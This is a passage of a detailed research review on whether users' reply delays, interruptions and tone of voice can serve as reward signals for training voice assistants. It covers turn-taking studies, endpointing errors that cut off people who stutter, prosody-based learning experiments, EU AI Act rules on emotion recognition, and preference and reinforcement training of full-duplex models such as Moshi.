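Researchers had long held that refusals come late, and the ten-language study seemed to support them. In a sample of 219 questions, "yes" came after about 75 ms on average and "no" after about 400 ms. But a few very late answers can raise an average considerably, so Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, looked at the whole spread of delays. They searched 185 recorded phone calls for requests, offers, invitations and similar proposals, and timed 195 replies. They found that 123 accepted the proposal, and counted the other 72 as refusals.

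Most acceptances and most refusals came within 700 ms. Refusals were more common than acceptances only among later replies, and the size of the difference depended on which point the researchers counted as the end of the pause.

| Delay measured up to | What counts as late | Refusals that were late | Acceptances that were late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first sound, including a breath | Over 750 ms | 15.3% | 4.1% |
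| The first word, including "um" or "well" | Over 700 ms | 25.0% | 8.9% |
| The first word after any "um" or "well" | Over 600 ms | 47.2% | 19.5% |

In one call, a woman turning down an invitation made her first sound after 151 ms but took 767 ms to reach the first word of her actual answer. Software could therefore log the same reply as fast or slow, depending on whether it ignores breaths and removes "um" from transcripts.

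By the first measure, 11 refusals and 5 acceptances were late, so 69% of late replies were refusals. But 61 of the 72 refusals were not late, and a system that relied on delay would miss them. The 69% also depends on how common refusals are. If only 10% of replies to an assistant were objections, and objections and other replies were late as often as refusals and acceptances were here, 1,000 replies would include about 15 late objections and 37 late replies that were not objections. Only 29% of late replies would then be objections.

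Kendrick and Torreira found a closer link between delay and hedging. Over a quarter of the acceptances came with some reservation, such as "yes, as far as I know". These typically began after about 500 ms, compared with 275 ms for plain acceptances. Replies that began with "well" were refusals 78% of the time, compared with 21% for replies that began without "well", "um" or an audible breath.

A late reply can also mean that the person didn't hear or understand the previous speaker. Kendrick (2015) examined 169 cases in which people signalled this kind of trouble, most often after about 700 ms. Refusals became more common at roughly the same delay in the phone calls, and a later experiment by Roberts and Francis found that listeners' ratings of willingness dropped between 700 and 800 ms. A user who takes that long to reply may dislike the answer or may not have heard or understood it.

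### Why the timing changes with a machine

People often delay a refusal while they soften it. Kendrick and Torreira found 18 blunt refusals, which contained an outright "no" and nothing to soften it. A third of these began before the other person had finished speaking, and none came more than 800 ms afterwards. Of the other 54 refusals, 28% came later than that. Someone who sees no need to be polite to a machine may refuse bluntly, and a rejection would then come sooner than an acceptance.

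The usual gap also depends on predicting when the other speaker will finish. Levinson and Torreira explain that people need at least 600 ms to prepare a word, so they can reply within 200 ms only by planning during the other person's turn. If an assistant's intonation doesn't make clear that it is about to stop, the user has to wait for silence. Levinson and Torreira estimate that noticing the silence and choosing between two prepared replies takes about 550 ms. That is close to the delay that suggests reluctance in a phone call, even though the user may have no doubts.

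Ordinary thinking adds more time. *Working Together* describes an experiment in which people took 640 to 950 ms to answer quiz questions, partly because they had to search their memory. Similarly, a user who is asked which day would suit them for a dentist's appointment has to remember their week. If they are cooking or driving, they may take even longer to reply, for reasons unrelated to the question.

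In the ten-language study, people answered faster when the questioner was looking at them and when they nodded or shook their own head. A smart speaker can't look at the user, and if the user nods, its microphone records only silence.

The length of delay that suggests a refusal also depends on the medium. *Dispreferred responses when texting* analysed 329 text-message exchanges containing a request or an invitation, and found that replies delayed by more than a minute were much more likely to be a "no". In speech, the corresponding delay is under a second. Spoken conversation with a machine may have its own threshold, which could shift as people get used to a particular assistant.

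### Delay and satisfaction with voice assistants

The evidence is clearer for the assistant's delays than for the user's. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people talked to virtual characters that replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. When asked which character they liked most, 31 chose one with the shortest delay, 12 chose one with the middle delay and 11 chose one with the longest. A satisfaction measure based on all the silence in a conversation would therefore partly measure how fast the system replies.

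In *Beyond Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared people's speech with their ratings more directly. Each of 49 people used three assistants, one designed to be good, one mediocre and one bad. Users spoke for a larger share of the time in sessions they rated positively than in those they rated negatively, and the positive sessions were shorter. Both effects were small.

The design makes these differences hard to interpret. The bad assistant waited 9 seconds before each response, while the good one had no added delay. The bad assistant also gave longer answers, handled errors badly, sounded irritated and had poor audio. Long waits and long answers by themselves lengthen a session and reduce the share of it taken up by the user's speech. The silence could therefore come from the assistant's settings even if the user's timing never changed. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't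 say which feature caused which change in speech because they varied so many at once. No correlation between an individual speech feature and satisfaction remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

To test whether a user's pause before replying shows satisfaction, an experiment would have to keep the assistant's delay constant, vary only the quality of its answers and time the user's replies. The questions would also have to take equally long to think about.

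When the user doesn't reply, there is no gap to measure. The length of the silence doesn't separate satisfied users from those who gave up, just as dwell time on a web page doesn't. Later events sometimes distinguish the two, though many answers have no such follow-up. For example, if the user asks for an egg timer and lets it run to the end, the assistant probably set the right one, but if they cancel it after five seconds, the assistant may have misheard.

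### Cutting the user off

All these measurements depend on the assistant knowing when the user has finished speaking. A component called the endpointer decides when a turn is over, partly from how long the user has been silent. If it decides too early, the assistant cuts the user off, but waiting longer delays every answer.

No single cut-off can reliably separate a pause within a turn from the end of one. Levinson and Torreira report that when the same speaker continues after a silence, the silence is on average about 140 ms longer than a gap between speakers, so a longer silence doesn't reliably mean that the speaker has finished. The cut-off also affects which pauses appear in the log. If an endpointer (software that detects the end of a turn) ends every turn after one second of silence, any longer pause within a turn is logged as the end of that turn.

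Suppose a user says "How long do I boil an egg…", pauses, and then adds "…if it's a duck egg?" The assistant mistakes the pause for the end of the question and starts talking about hen's eggs before the user finishes. In the log, this looks like a complete question, an answer, an interruption and a corrected request. Training might then treat the first answer as rejected and the second as preferred, even though the user was only finishing their sentence.

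Voice assistants mistake some people's pauses for the end of speech more often than others'. About 1% of people stutter, and stuttering can include blocks, in which speech stops briefly while the speaker is trying to continue. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an Apple study, surveyed 61 people who stutter. Of these, 25 said that voice assistants cut them off often or always. Among the 57 who had ever been cut off, 44 blamed a pause or block that the system took for the end. One participant said that being cut off made them feel pressure to rush, which made their speech worse. This presumably made further cut-offs more likely.

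Of the 59 who had used voice assistants, 22 said they often or always tried to revise what they said because of recognition errors. In a log, those revisions could look like complaints about the answers. For example, two users might each object to 5% of answers, but the assistant cuts one off in 20% of requests, and that user repeats the request each time. If the log counts every repetition as a complaint, this user could appear to object to 25% of answers, five times the other user's rate.

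Lea and colleagues also collected voice commands from 91 people who stutter. For people with moderate or severe stuttering, Apple's system cut off more than 20% of the recordings. Adjusting the endpointer with recordings of stuttered speech reduced the cut-offs by 79% without requiring a new speech recogniser.

Voice agents from 2025 and early 2026 still interrupt people. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI in phone calls with simulated customers. xAI's agent had the highest interrupt rate, at 84%. In one call, Google's agent said "Hello!" when the customer was partway through the word "problems", then interrupted four more times in about three minutes. Accents greatly reduced the number of tasks that xAI's agent completed but hardly affected Google's, so the speakers who are worst served may differ between companies. The test varied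 accents, noise and turn-taking but not stuttering, and it doesn't show whether these agents match Apple's improvement.

Developers can train newer models to wait, but some phones already have a simpler solution, a button the user holds down while speaking. In Apple's survey, all 27 people whose device had this feature found it useful, most often because it stopped the assistant from cutting them off. The button would also give researchers cleaner data on pauses, because the user marks the end of the turn.

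## Does tone of voice carry a usable reward?

In *Learning to refine behavior using prosodic feedback*, Kim and Scassellati (2007) used a tutor's tone of voice to teach a humanoid robot called Nico how to wave. The robot chose among nine waves, which differed in how far and how fast its elbow swung. After each wave the tutor spoke, and a classifier measured 15 features of the tutor's prosody, compared the remark with the three most similar examples in its training data, and labelled it approval or disapproval. The robot used these labels as rewards for Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. Over a series of attempts, it learned the wave the tutor wanted.

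Breazeal (2002) had already given a reason to expect this to work. Parents exaggerate their pitch and loudness when they talk to babies who don't yet understand words, and studies in several languages found distinct pitch patterns for approval and prohibition.

Nico's task was easy, though, because it listened to only one person, its classifier was already trained on that person's voice, and the person was speaking to judge the wave. Someone who asks a voice assistant about boiling eggs wants an answer, and their tone may have nothing to do with the assistant's previous answer.

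### Turning a voice into a number

A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second, which gives a long series of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, compute two simple features from it:

$$\text{loudness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |x_i| \qquad\qquad \text{energy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^2$$

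If a user speaks up enough to double the sound pressure, loudness doubles and energy quadruples. Halving the distance to the microphone has roughly the same effect, so these features can't distinguish a raised voice from a step towards the device.

Pitch is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, in cycles per second (hertz). Other features describe voice quality. Jitter is the variation in length from one vibration to the next, and the harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the regular, tonal part of the sound with the breathy part. The spectral centroid is the average of the frequencies in the sound, weighted by their strength, and voices with a high centroid sound bright.

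Such a number can enter learning in three ways:

- **As the sign of the reward.** An approving tone counts as +1 and a disapproving tone as −1, whatever the words. Nico learned this way.
- **As its size.** The word decides between plus and minus, and the tone decides how much.
- **As a weight.** The word alone sets the reward, and the tone decides how strongly that piece of feedback counts in training.

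Suppose a robot's action gets two calm "yes"es, each with an emphasis of 1, and one sharp "no" with an emphasis of 3.

| Use of tone | Calculation | Estimated value of the action |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 | 0.33 |
| Size | (1 + 1 − 3) / 3 | −0.33 |
| Weight | (1×1 + 1×1 − 3×1) / (1 + 1 + 3) | −0.20 |

In this example, a good action is rated as bad whether tone sets the size of the reward or its weight. The two methods differ more when the sharp "no" is the only feedback, because the estimate is then −3 if tone sets the size and −1 if it sets the weight. Using tone to set the sign is the riskiest choice, because a misheard tone reverses the feedback. With the other two methods, the word still determines the sign.

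### Fourteen people saying "yes" and "no"

Knierim and colleagues tested whether people's tone carries information beyond their words. They paired 28 people, most of them students. One person in each pair, the teacher, watched a robot on a grid and had to get it to carry a nut to a squirrel while avoiding three bombs. The teacher could say only "yes" and "no". The other person secretly steered the robot while looking at an empty grid and listening to the teacher's voice.

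To measure how good each move was, the team used the advantage function from reinforcement learning:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the score from playing perfectly from position $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the score from making move $a$ first and playing perfectly afterwards. The best move has an advantage of zero. A step directly away from the goal typically has an advantage of −2, since the robot loses one point for that step and another for coming back.

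"No" was louder than "yes" for 13 of the 14 teachers, and differed in pitch for 7. But this adds no information beyond the word itself. To be useful, tone would have to distinguish a slightly bad move from a terrible one, and the evidence that it did was weak. Loudness correlated significantly with advantage for only 3 teachers, and for one of them the correlation was in the opposite direction. None of the correlations was stronger than 0.25, and there was no reliable relationship across the whole group (p = 0.23). Pitch was related to advantage for one teacher, while word length and repetition were not related to it for any.

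Even these few correlations may partly reflect the words teachers used. Before calculating them, the team made the loudness of every "no" negative, so a teacher who always spoke at the same volume would still show a positive correlation if they tended to say "yes" to good moves and "no" to bad ones.

Timing may explain part of the weak result. In *How people talk when teaching a robot* (Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues, 2008), people talked freely to a robotic dinosaur while it chose toy buildings to knock down. They often spoke before the robot had finished acting, and what they said depended on how it had done so far. The third time the robot made the same mistake, it might therefore get a sharper "no" than the first time. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward for an action does not depend on this kind of history.

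Knierim and colleagues next tested whether tone would help TAMER, an algorithm that learns to predict a person's feedback for each move and then picks the move with the highest prediction. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER spreads each "yes" or "no" over the last three moves. Their new version set the size of the reward by averaging loudness, energy and pitch, after adjusting each for the teacher's normal voice. They had recorded that voice at the start, while the teacher read a short passage aloud.

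This test used only the four sessions with complete logs. It was also offline, so the algorithm learned from recorded moves instead of choosing its own. The version with tone picked significantly more optimal moves than the version with words alone for three of the four teachers, but the difference wasn't significant for the four as a group.

Even the three successes have another possible explanation. Because "no" was usually louder, adding loudness to the reward probably made "no" count for more than "yes". That alone could help, since the teachers as a group said "yes" more often. Without a comparison to a version that gave every "no" the same extra weight, we can't tell whether the differences between one "no" and another taught the algorithm anything.

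### One player and three Atari games

In their second study, Knierim and colleagues recorded one person playing three Atari games for ten minutes each while saying "yes" and "no". The player again said "no" with more energy than "yes". This time, pitch was related to the size of the gain or loss. A higher-pitched "yes" tended to go with more points, and a higher-pitched "no" with fewer.

The team added the recordings to T-REX, an algorithm that learns a reward function from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. T-REX scores each moment of play and adds up the scores. Training pushes the total for the better demonstration above the total for the worse one. Reward models for chatbots learn from preference pairs in much the same way.

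The addition compares short clips of play during which the player spoke. If two clips have predicted rewards $R_m$ and $R_n$, and the player's pitch was $p_m$ and $p_n$, the method computes

$$\text{sim} = \frac{1}{1 + |R_m - R_n|} \qquad\qquad t = t_0 + |p_m - p_n|$$

where $t_0$ is a small constant and the pitch difference is on a normalised scale. Training tries to make $\text{sim}/t$ high for clips with the same word, compared with clips with different words. Two "yes" clips therefore get similar rewards, and the pull is stronger when their pitch is similar. If the predicted rewards are 3 and 4, the similarity is 0.5. With $t_0 = 0.5$, dividing by $t$ gives 1 when the pitches match and 0.5 when they differ by 0.5. Tone serves here as a weight.

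| Game | Correlation of pitch with reward, "yes" | Correlation of pitch with reward, "no" | Score without voice | Score with voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.13 (not significant) | −0.12 (not significant) | 414 | 663 |
| Seaquest | 0.20 | −0.77 | 679 | 704 |
| Space Invaders | 0.37 | −0.38 | 1,235 | 1,781 |

The scores rose by 60%, 4% and 44%, but the new method added both the words and their pitch, and the team did not test the words alone. The differences between games suggest that much of the improvement came from the words. Ms. Pac-Man improved the most despite having the weakest link between pitch and reward, while Seaquest hardly improved despite having the strongest link for the word "no".

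Each score is an average over 30 games, taken from the best of three training runs with different random starts. The scores therefore don't show how often the method does worse. The gap in Seaquest is small enough that a different random start might erase it.

Both studies were also staged. The instructions in the first asked teachers to be as expressive as possible and to imagine they were talking to a two-year-old. The Atari player knew that the system could detect pitch and intensity. Emphasis that people add so that a machine will detect it is close to explicit feedback. The people who talked to the dinosaur used intensely emotional voices without any such instructions, so the expressiveness isn't just a product of the experiment, but they were also teaching. The studies make it plausible that a robot's trainer could use tone to add emphasis, but they provide little evidence about people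 who just want a question answered.

### Predicting a bad experience from speech

Ma and colleagues studied 49 people who each used a good, a mediocre and a bad voice assistant. They labelled each of the 147 sessions positive, neutral or negative based on the user's answers to a questionnaire. They then trained classifiers to predict the label from features of the user's speech. The best one, a support vector machine, was right 76.5% of the time, and a small neural network did about as well. Random guessing would score 33.3%, and always guessing "negative", the most common label, would score 36.7%.

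A much stronger baseline ignores voice and predicts the label only from which assistant the person had used. It could be right 84% of the time, because in 124 of the 147 sessions the good assistant got a positive label, the mediocre one a neutral label and the bad one a negative label.

The classifier may have been picking up clues about which assistant the person was using. Its features included speech activity and pauses, which the bad assistant's long delays alone could have changed. The mediocre and bad assistants also played background noise, some of which could have reached the user's microphone. A better test would be to predict who disliked the good assistant, but only 8 people did not rate it positively.

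The way the team divided the data may also have inflated the accuracy. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. They kept the mix of labels the same in each part, but do not mention keeping each speaker's recordings in the same part. No number of correct answers out of 29 or 30 sessions gives 74.56%, the accuracy reported for the last part, so the classifier probably worked on shorter clips. If clips from one session were used in both training and testing, the classifier could have recognised the person's voice or room and repeated the label it had learned. It might be considerably less accurate with new users.

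Loudness is also hard to use as a reward because its link to displeasure differed between the studies. People spoke more quietly in the sessions they rated negatively, so a reward that treated a loud voice as displeasure would have favoured the bad assistant. Knierim's teachers, however, raised their voices to say "no". Perhaps people speak up to correct a learner and lose energy when an assistant keeps failing them.

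### Do audio models use what they hear?

Instead of the hand-picked features, a developer might use an audio language model, which takes sound as input, to judge whether a reply suited the user's tone. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tested whether such judges respond to tone. The researchers recorded the same words in two ways, for instance angrily and sadly, and wrote a suitable reply for each. A judge that uses only the words has no basis for choosing between the replies.

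In the realistic version of the test, the judge heard one recording and chose between the two replies. In an easier version, it heard both recordings and matched them with the replies. The team also built long conversations in which the user becomes frustrated at one of two points, and the right reply depends on what went wrong there. The table shows the best score by any of the 11 models after they were given a hint to listen for emotion or for the moment it changed. Guessing would score 50%.

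| What the judge hears | Best model, one recording | Best model, both recordings | Median person, one recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single remark | 65.3% | 91.0% | 63% |
| A long conversation | 54.5% | 79.4% | 90% |

On single remarks, the best model did about as well as people, who weren't very good either. Seven students scored between 54% and 72%, and only one of the researchers scored 100%. A few seconds of tone may not contain enough information to choose the right reply. In long conversations, the models scored close to chance, while people did very well because they could hear the voice change and relate it to what had just happened.

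To find out why models failed, Miller and colleagues tested recognizing the emotion and choosing a reply separately. Google's Gemini 3 Pro could often name the emotion in a single remark, and could pick the right reply when told the emotion in writing. Yet on items where it did both, it still chose the wrong reply 26% of the time when given only the recording. The recordings were synthetic, but a check with real speech produced a very similar pattern of errors. The audit covered models up to Gemini 3, so later ones may do better.

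*Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in what assistants do. In each of its 480 scenarios, a simulated customer asks for something like a cheap flight and has three other wishes they don't mention at first. The assistant can ask questions, recommend one of 11 options or confirm a choice. When an option doesn't meet one of the less important wishes, the customer says only "That could work…" in a hesitant voice. An assistant that doesn't notice the hesitation may book the wrong flight.

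| What the assistant receives | Tasks solved, average of two audio models |
|---|---|
| The words alone | 14.3% |
| The words and the sound | 15.1% |
| The words and a written emotion label from a separate speech classifier | 29.0% or 32.5%, depending on the classifier |
| The words and the model's own written guess at whether the customer is satisfied | 39.6% |
| The words and the correct answer to that question | 40.5% |

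When asked directly whether the customer was satisfied, one of the two models answered correctly from the sound 85% of the time. But it acted on this judgment only when it first wrote the answer down. Both are small open models, so stronger systems may not need the extra step.

Part of the benefit may come from the reminder that a customer might be unsatisfied, rather than from tone. In a smaller test with five text models, success was 34.8% without a label and 68.1% with the correct one. A label that always read "unresolved" raised success to 53.3%, which is more than half of that gain, because it discouraged the models from settling too early. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a written guess based on the words alone, so they can't say how much of the 39.6% depends on sound.

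When the customer stated the missing wish in words, the correct label helped the text models much less, raising success from 66.4% to 72.7%. Tone is most useful when the customer has a problem but doesn't say so. Someone training a model on logs could use tone to avoid treating a hesitant "okay" as approval, even if tone isn't precise enough to set a reward.

Recent training methods mostly avoid using a real user's tone to judge the last answer. *EchoChat* (2026) gives a voice model a higher reward when its delivery suits the user's inferred emotion, so an irritated user doesn't automatically lower the score. If the inference is wrong, the model is rewarded for responding to the wrong emotion. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) compares two spoken versions of the same text and ranks higher the one whose emotion is closer to that in a recording of a person,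 so it doesn't need the user's emotion.

*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) comes closer to using emotion as a reward, but with a simulated user. The simulated user reacts to several possible replies at the same point in a conversation, and each reaction counts as +1, 0 or −1. Training then favours replies that lead to a better emotion than the alternatives. Because every reply starts from the same mood, the user's earlier mood doesn't affect the comparison. A real user hears only one reply at each point, so logs of real conversations can't provide this comparison.

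### Separating the answer from the speaker and the day

With real users, one way to think about a feature such as pitch is as a sum:

$$x = \mu_s + m_d + b\,q + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the speaker's usual value, $m_d$ is the effect of their day, $q$ is how much they liked the answer (the only term that belongs in the reward), $b$ is how strongly their voice reflects $q$, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else.

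The usual correction for $\mu_s$ is to subtract the speaker's average and divide by their standard deviation, as Knierim and colleagues did. A rise of 30 hertz is three standard deviations for someone whose pitch normally varies by 10 hertz, but only one for someone whose pitch varies by 30. The correction requires earlier recordings of the person or a stored summary of their voice, which is hard to reconcile with discarding user audio for privacy.

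A baseline from last week doesn't remove $m_d$, because a user with a cold or a bad morning will sound different before the assistant has done anything. Subtracting the average for the current conversation would remove it, but would also remove real dissatisfaction. If every answer has been bad, irritation becomes the baseline, and only changes from one answer to the next remain. Neither correction helps if $b$ differs between people, and for one of Knierim's teachers the relationship between loudness and the quality of a move was reversed.

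Software that infers emotion from speech also makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) tested recent speech models in several languages and found that English was generally the easiest and Japanese the hardest. The gap in accuracy between male and female speakers depended on the model and the language. Giving a model the words as well as the sound often made it more accurate overall, but sometimes widened that gap.

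*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) audited two commercial voice models, one of them OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2. Both models recognised expressive speech more accurately in female-sounding voices, by 6.2 and 5.1 percentage points. They answered spoken questions 5.7 and 4.8 points less accurately when the voice had a Mandarin accent rather than a General American one. Earlier research reviewed in *CO-VADA* (2025) found more speech recognition errors for children and elderly people, and much worse performance for people with speech disorders such as dysarthria. These users have more reason to be annoyed, and the software is probably less reliable at detecting their annoyance.

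Gaps of this size can matter for training. Suppose two groups each dislike 200 of 1,000 answers, and a detector classifies satisfaction correctly 85% of the time for one group and 80% for the other.

| | Group with 85% accuracy | Group with 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Disliked answers the detector flags | 170 | 160 |
| Liked answers the detector flags | 120 | 160 |
| All flagged answers | 290 | 320 |
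| Share of flags that are right | 59% | 50% |

The second group appears harder to please, although both groups like the same number of answers. A model trained on these flags would also learn less about what the second group wants, because half of that group's apparent complaints are mistakes.

### What EU law says about inferring emotions

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) regulates this kind of inference. It defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which can include voice data. The Act's introductory recitals list satisfaction as one such emotion. They exclude physical states such as tiredness, and they also exclude merely detecting a raised voice, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A classifier that takes a raised voice as a sign of displeasure therefore seems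 to be covered.

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 5 prohibits systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50 requires those who use an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it | 2 August 2026 |
| Annex III classes other emotion recognition systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, data governance and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |

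The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the last date, for the Annex III rules, to December 2027. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duty to inform people was not delayed.

A company that learns from people's tone of voice when they talk to an assistant at home must tell them that it uses emotion recognition, and will have to follow the high-risk rules from December 2027. Using the same assistant to infer employees' frustration from their voices at work would probably be prohibited, even if the company only wanted to improve the assistant's answers.

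## Where does the reward come from when voice models are trained on timing?

A full-duplex model receives the user's barge-ins, murmurs and silences as input, but it does not necessarily learn from these reactions. In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) trained Moshi on its own conversations with the public, partly to stop it from talking over users. They used another AI model and a set of timing rules, rather than the users' reactions, to identify bad replies.

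### From live conversations to preference pairs

The method has six steps:

1. People talked freely with Moshi. The team gave them no topics and asked only that they not share personal information.
2. Speech recognition software transcribed the users' side and recorded when they said each word. The team then deleted the users' audio for privacy and kept Moshi's.
3. A language model, Mistral Large 2, scored each reply from 0 to 4 on seven criteria: helpfulness, safety, accuracy, following instructions, lively tone, talking over the user and failing to respond. Language models can't always judge timestamps reliably, so a program also checked for the two timing faults.
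4. The team produced a better version of each faulty reply it selected. If Moshi had cut in, the new reply started after the user had finished. If Moshi had stayed silent or said something wrong, Mistral wrote or revised the answer.
5. A speech synthesiser spoke the users' words again at their original times, and spoke any new replies in Moshi's voice.
6. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained Moshi to prefer the new reply to the old one.

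None of these steps is designed to use the user's reaction. Mistral is instructed to judge each reply against the turns before it. The transcript may also contain what the user said next, so a complaint could still affect the score, but Mistral isn't told to look for one. When Mistral writes a better reply, it receives the conversation only up to the user's last turn before the bad reply, so a later correction such as "no, a duck egg" would be missing. The user's tone is also lost, because the synthetic voice keeps the pauses and rhythm but not the finer prosody.

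DPO compares only the text of the two replies, but this is enough to teach timing. Moshi produces text in step with its speech, at 12.5 frames a second, and fills frames without a new word with padding. A reply that starts later therefore has more padding before its first word. When the team also compared the audio, accuracy on spoken questions was about 35%, compared with 39.2% for text alone. This may be because the new replies were better in content and timing but not in sound.

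### Teaching a quiet model to speak

The conversations yielded 154,301 preference pairs with unique contexts. Timing was the only problem in 57% of them, and both timing and content were problems in another 23%. In 82% of the timing-only pairs, Moshi failed to answer in time, and in the rest it interrupted.

Wu and colleagues trained separate versions on different types of pair. The table's last column gives the number of words Moshi produced before reaching 20 padding tokens. This number rises with the length of Moshi's replies.

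| Training pairs | Number | Question answering | Safety | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Moshi) | – | 36.1% | 70.9% | 20.8 |
| Bad content only | 30,045 | 36.7% | 67.7% | 26.5 |
| Moshi cut in | 16,177 | 37.2% | 70.1% | 26.1 |
| Moshi stayed silent | 72,223 | 39.4% | 77.2% | 88.5 |
| All unique contexts | 154,301 | 39.8% | 77.8% | 81.2 |
| Final selection | 93,490 | 39.2% | 77.8% | 51.4 |

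The final selection raised question answering by 3.1 points and safety by 6.9. Surprisingly, training on the silence pairs alone produced gains about as large. A silent model can't answer a question correctly, so learning to respond may explain part of the improvement. Mistral also generated the preferred answers in these pairs, so Moshi may have picked up some of Mistral's knowledge and caution. There were also more silence pairs than any other kind.

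The silence pairs also made Moshi talk far too much. In each pair, speaking is preferred to staying quiet, so the pairs don't teach the model when it has said enough. The word count rose from 20.8 to 88.5, and adding pairs in which Moshi should have waited reduced it only to 87.0. The team then cut the share of pairs whose only fault was a missing or late reply from 47% to about 10%, which lowered the count to 51.4. For live use, they also applied a "padding multiplier", which presumably makes silence more likely, and chose its value by talking to the model. With a second voice, even the final selection of pairs raised the count from 19.3 to 91.3.

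The team had people talk with both versions and other people rate the transcripts. Raters found the trained version more engaging in conversations of all lengths. They also found it more coherent and helpful in conversations of about 30 seconds, but the results on these two measures were mixed for longer ones. Under the rating guide, a chatbot earned high engagement scores for asking questions and keeping the conversation going, which probably favoured the more talkative version. The people who talked to Moshi did not rate it, though Wu and colleagues suggest collecting their ratings in future.

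### Rewarding good timing

In 2026, several teams trained full-duplex models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model produces a group of different continuations, often 8 or 16, from the same moment in a conversation. Each continuation $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and training compares it with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

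Training makes continuations with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. A live user could hear only one continuation, so the user's side of the conversation comes from a recording or a script, and no user can object to what the model says.

*Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) rewards a model for speaking at about the time a person did in a recorded conversation. *HIPLEX* (Jung, Park et al., 2026) also uses recorded conversations but adds a language model's score for what the voice model says. *Duopra* (Chen, Cheng et al., 2026) trains a voice agent that carries out tasks, such as adding a product to a shopping cart. *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) rewards a model for telling interruptions from backchannels, and replaces GRPO's sampling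 with a direct calculation.

| Work | What earns reward | Source of the labels | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Starting, murmuring and stopping at the right time | When people spoke in recorded conversations | Average error in starting time of 0.69 s, against 0.98 s for a model without this training |
| Jung and colleagues | Good timing, and relevant and coherent replies | Events in recorded conversations, and a language model's scores | Moshi took over in 31% of natural pauses, against 45% with ordinary GRPO |
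| Chen and colleagues | Completing a request correctly and promptly | Scripted requests with known correct actions, and a language model's check of the answers | 47.7% of test requests completed, against 26.0% before reinforcement learning |
| Hu and colleagues | Stopping for an interruption and talking on through a backchannel | Recorded clips labelled as one or the other | The model Lychee-FD stopped for 96% of interruptions (up from 85%) and 13% of backchannels (down from 51%) |

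For the start of a turn, Li and colleagues use the reward

$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{\tau^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the time between the model's start and the person's, and $\sigma$ sets how much error the reward tolerates. If $\sigma$ is half a second, a perfectly timed start earns 1, a start half a second off earns 0.61, and one a full second off earns 0.14. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the person in the recording didn't choose the only acceptable moment, since timing varies between speakers, languages and settings.

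This reward also takes barge-ins into account, but as events the model must handle. The model loses reward if it keeps talking for too long after the user interrupts. If it stops at once, it avoids the penalty, whether or not it gave the right time for boiling an egg.

In *Duopra*, what the user says can change which actions count as correct. For example, one test request starts with two laptops and ends with one tablet. During training, the agent loses 0.6 points for each value it uses that the user has already corrected. These corrections are scripted, though, so they are changes to the request, not reactions to the agent's answers.

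Rewarding the right timing doesn't guarantee a better result. In their first round of reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues gave the agent small rewards for acting promptly, along with rewards for correct calls and answers. The agent then used its tools in 56.3% of test sessions, up from 44.7%, but completed only 26.7% of sessions, up from 26.0%. The large improvement came after a second round, which scored the outcome of the whole request and added harder tasks. By the end, the agent had stopped producing backchannels in the tests.

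Jung and colleagues found that rewarding timing alone could make the content of replies worse. When the reward left out the language model's score for content, the quality of Moshi's replies to interruptions fell from 3.77 to 2.33 on the benchmark's scale. With that score included, quality rose to 4.08. The result in the table covers only natural pauses. Moshi did worse on synthetic pauses after training, taking over every time, compared with 42% of the time before.

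Jung and colleagues also had to decide which of the model's choices to penalize for a poor score. If a reply comes too late, a penalty spread over the whole continuation also discourages replying, so they penalized only the wait beforehand. When they instead assigned rewards and penalties to randomly chosen moments, Moshi answered only 6.7% of turns. Even with the targeted method, PersonaPlex, a talkative model related to Moshi, became nearly silent until they gave more weight to starting to speak.

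### Stopping more often or listening better

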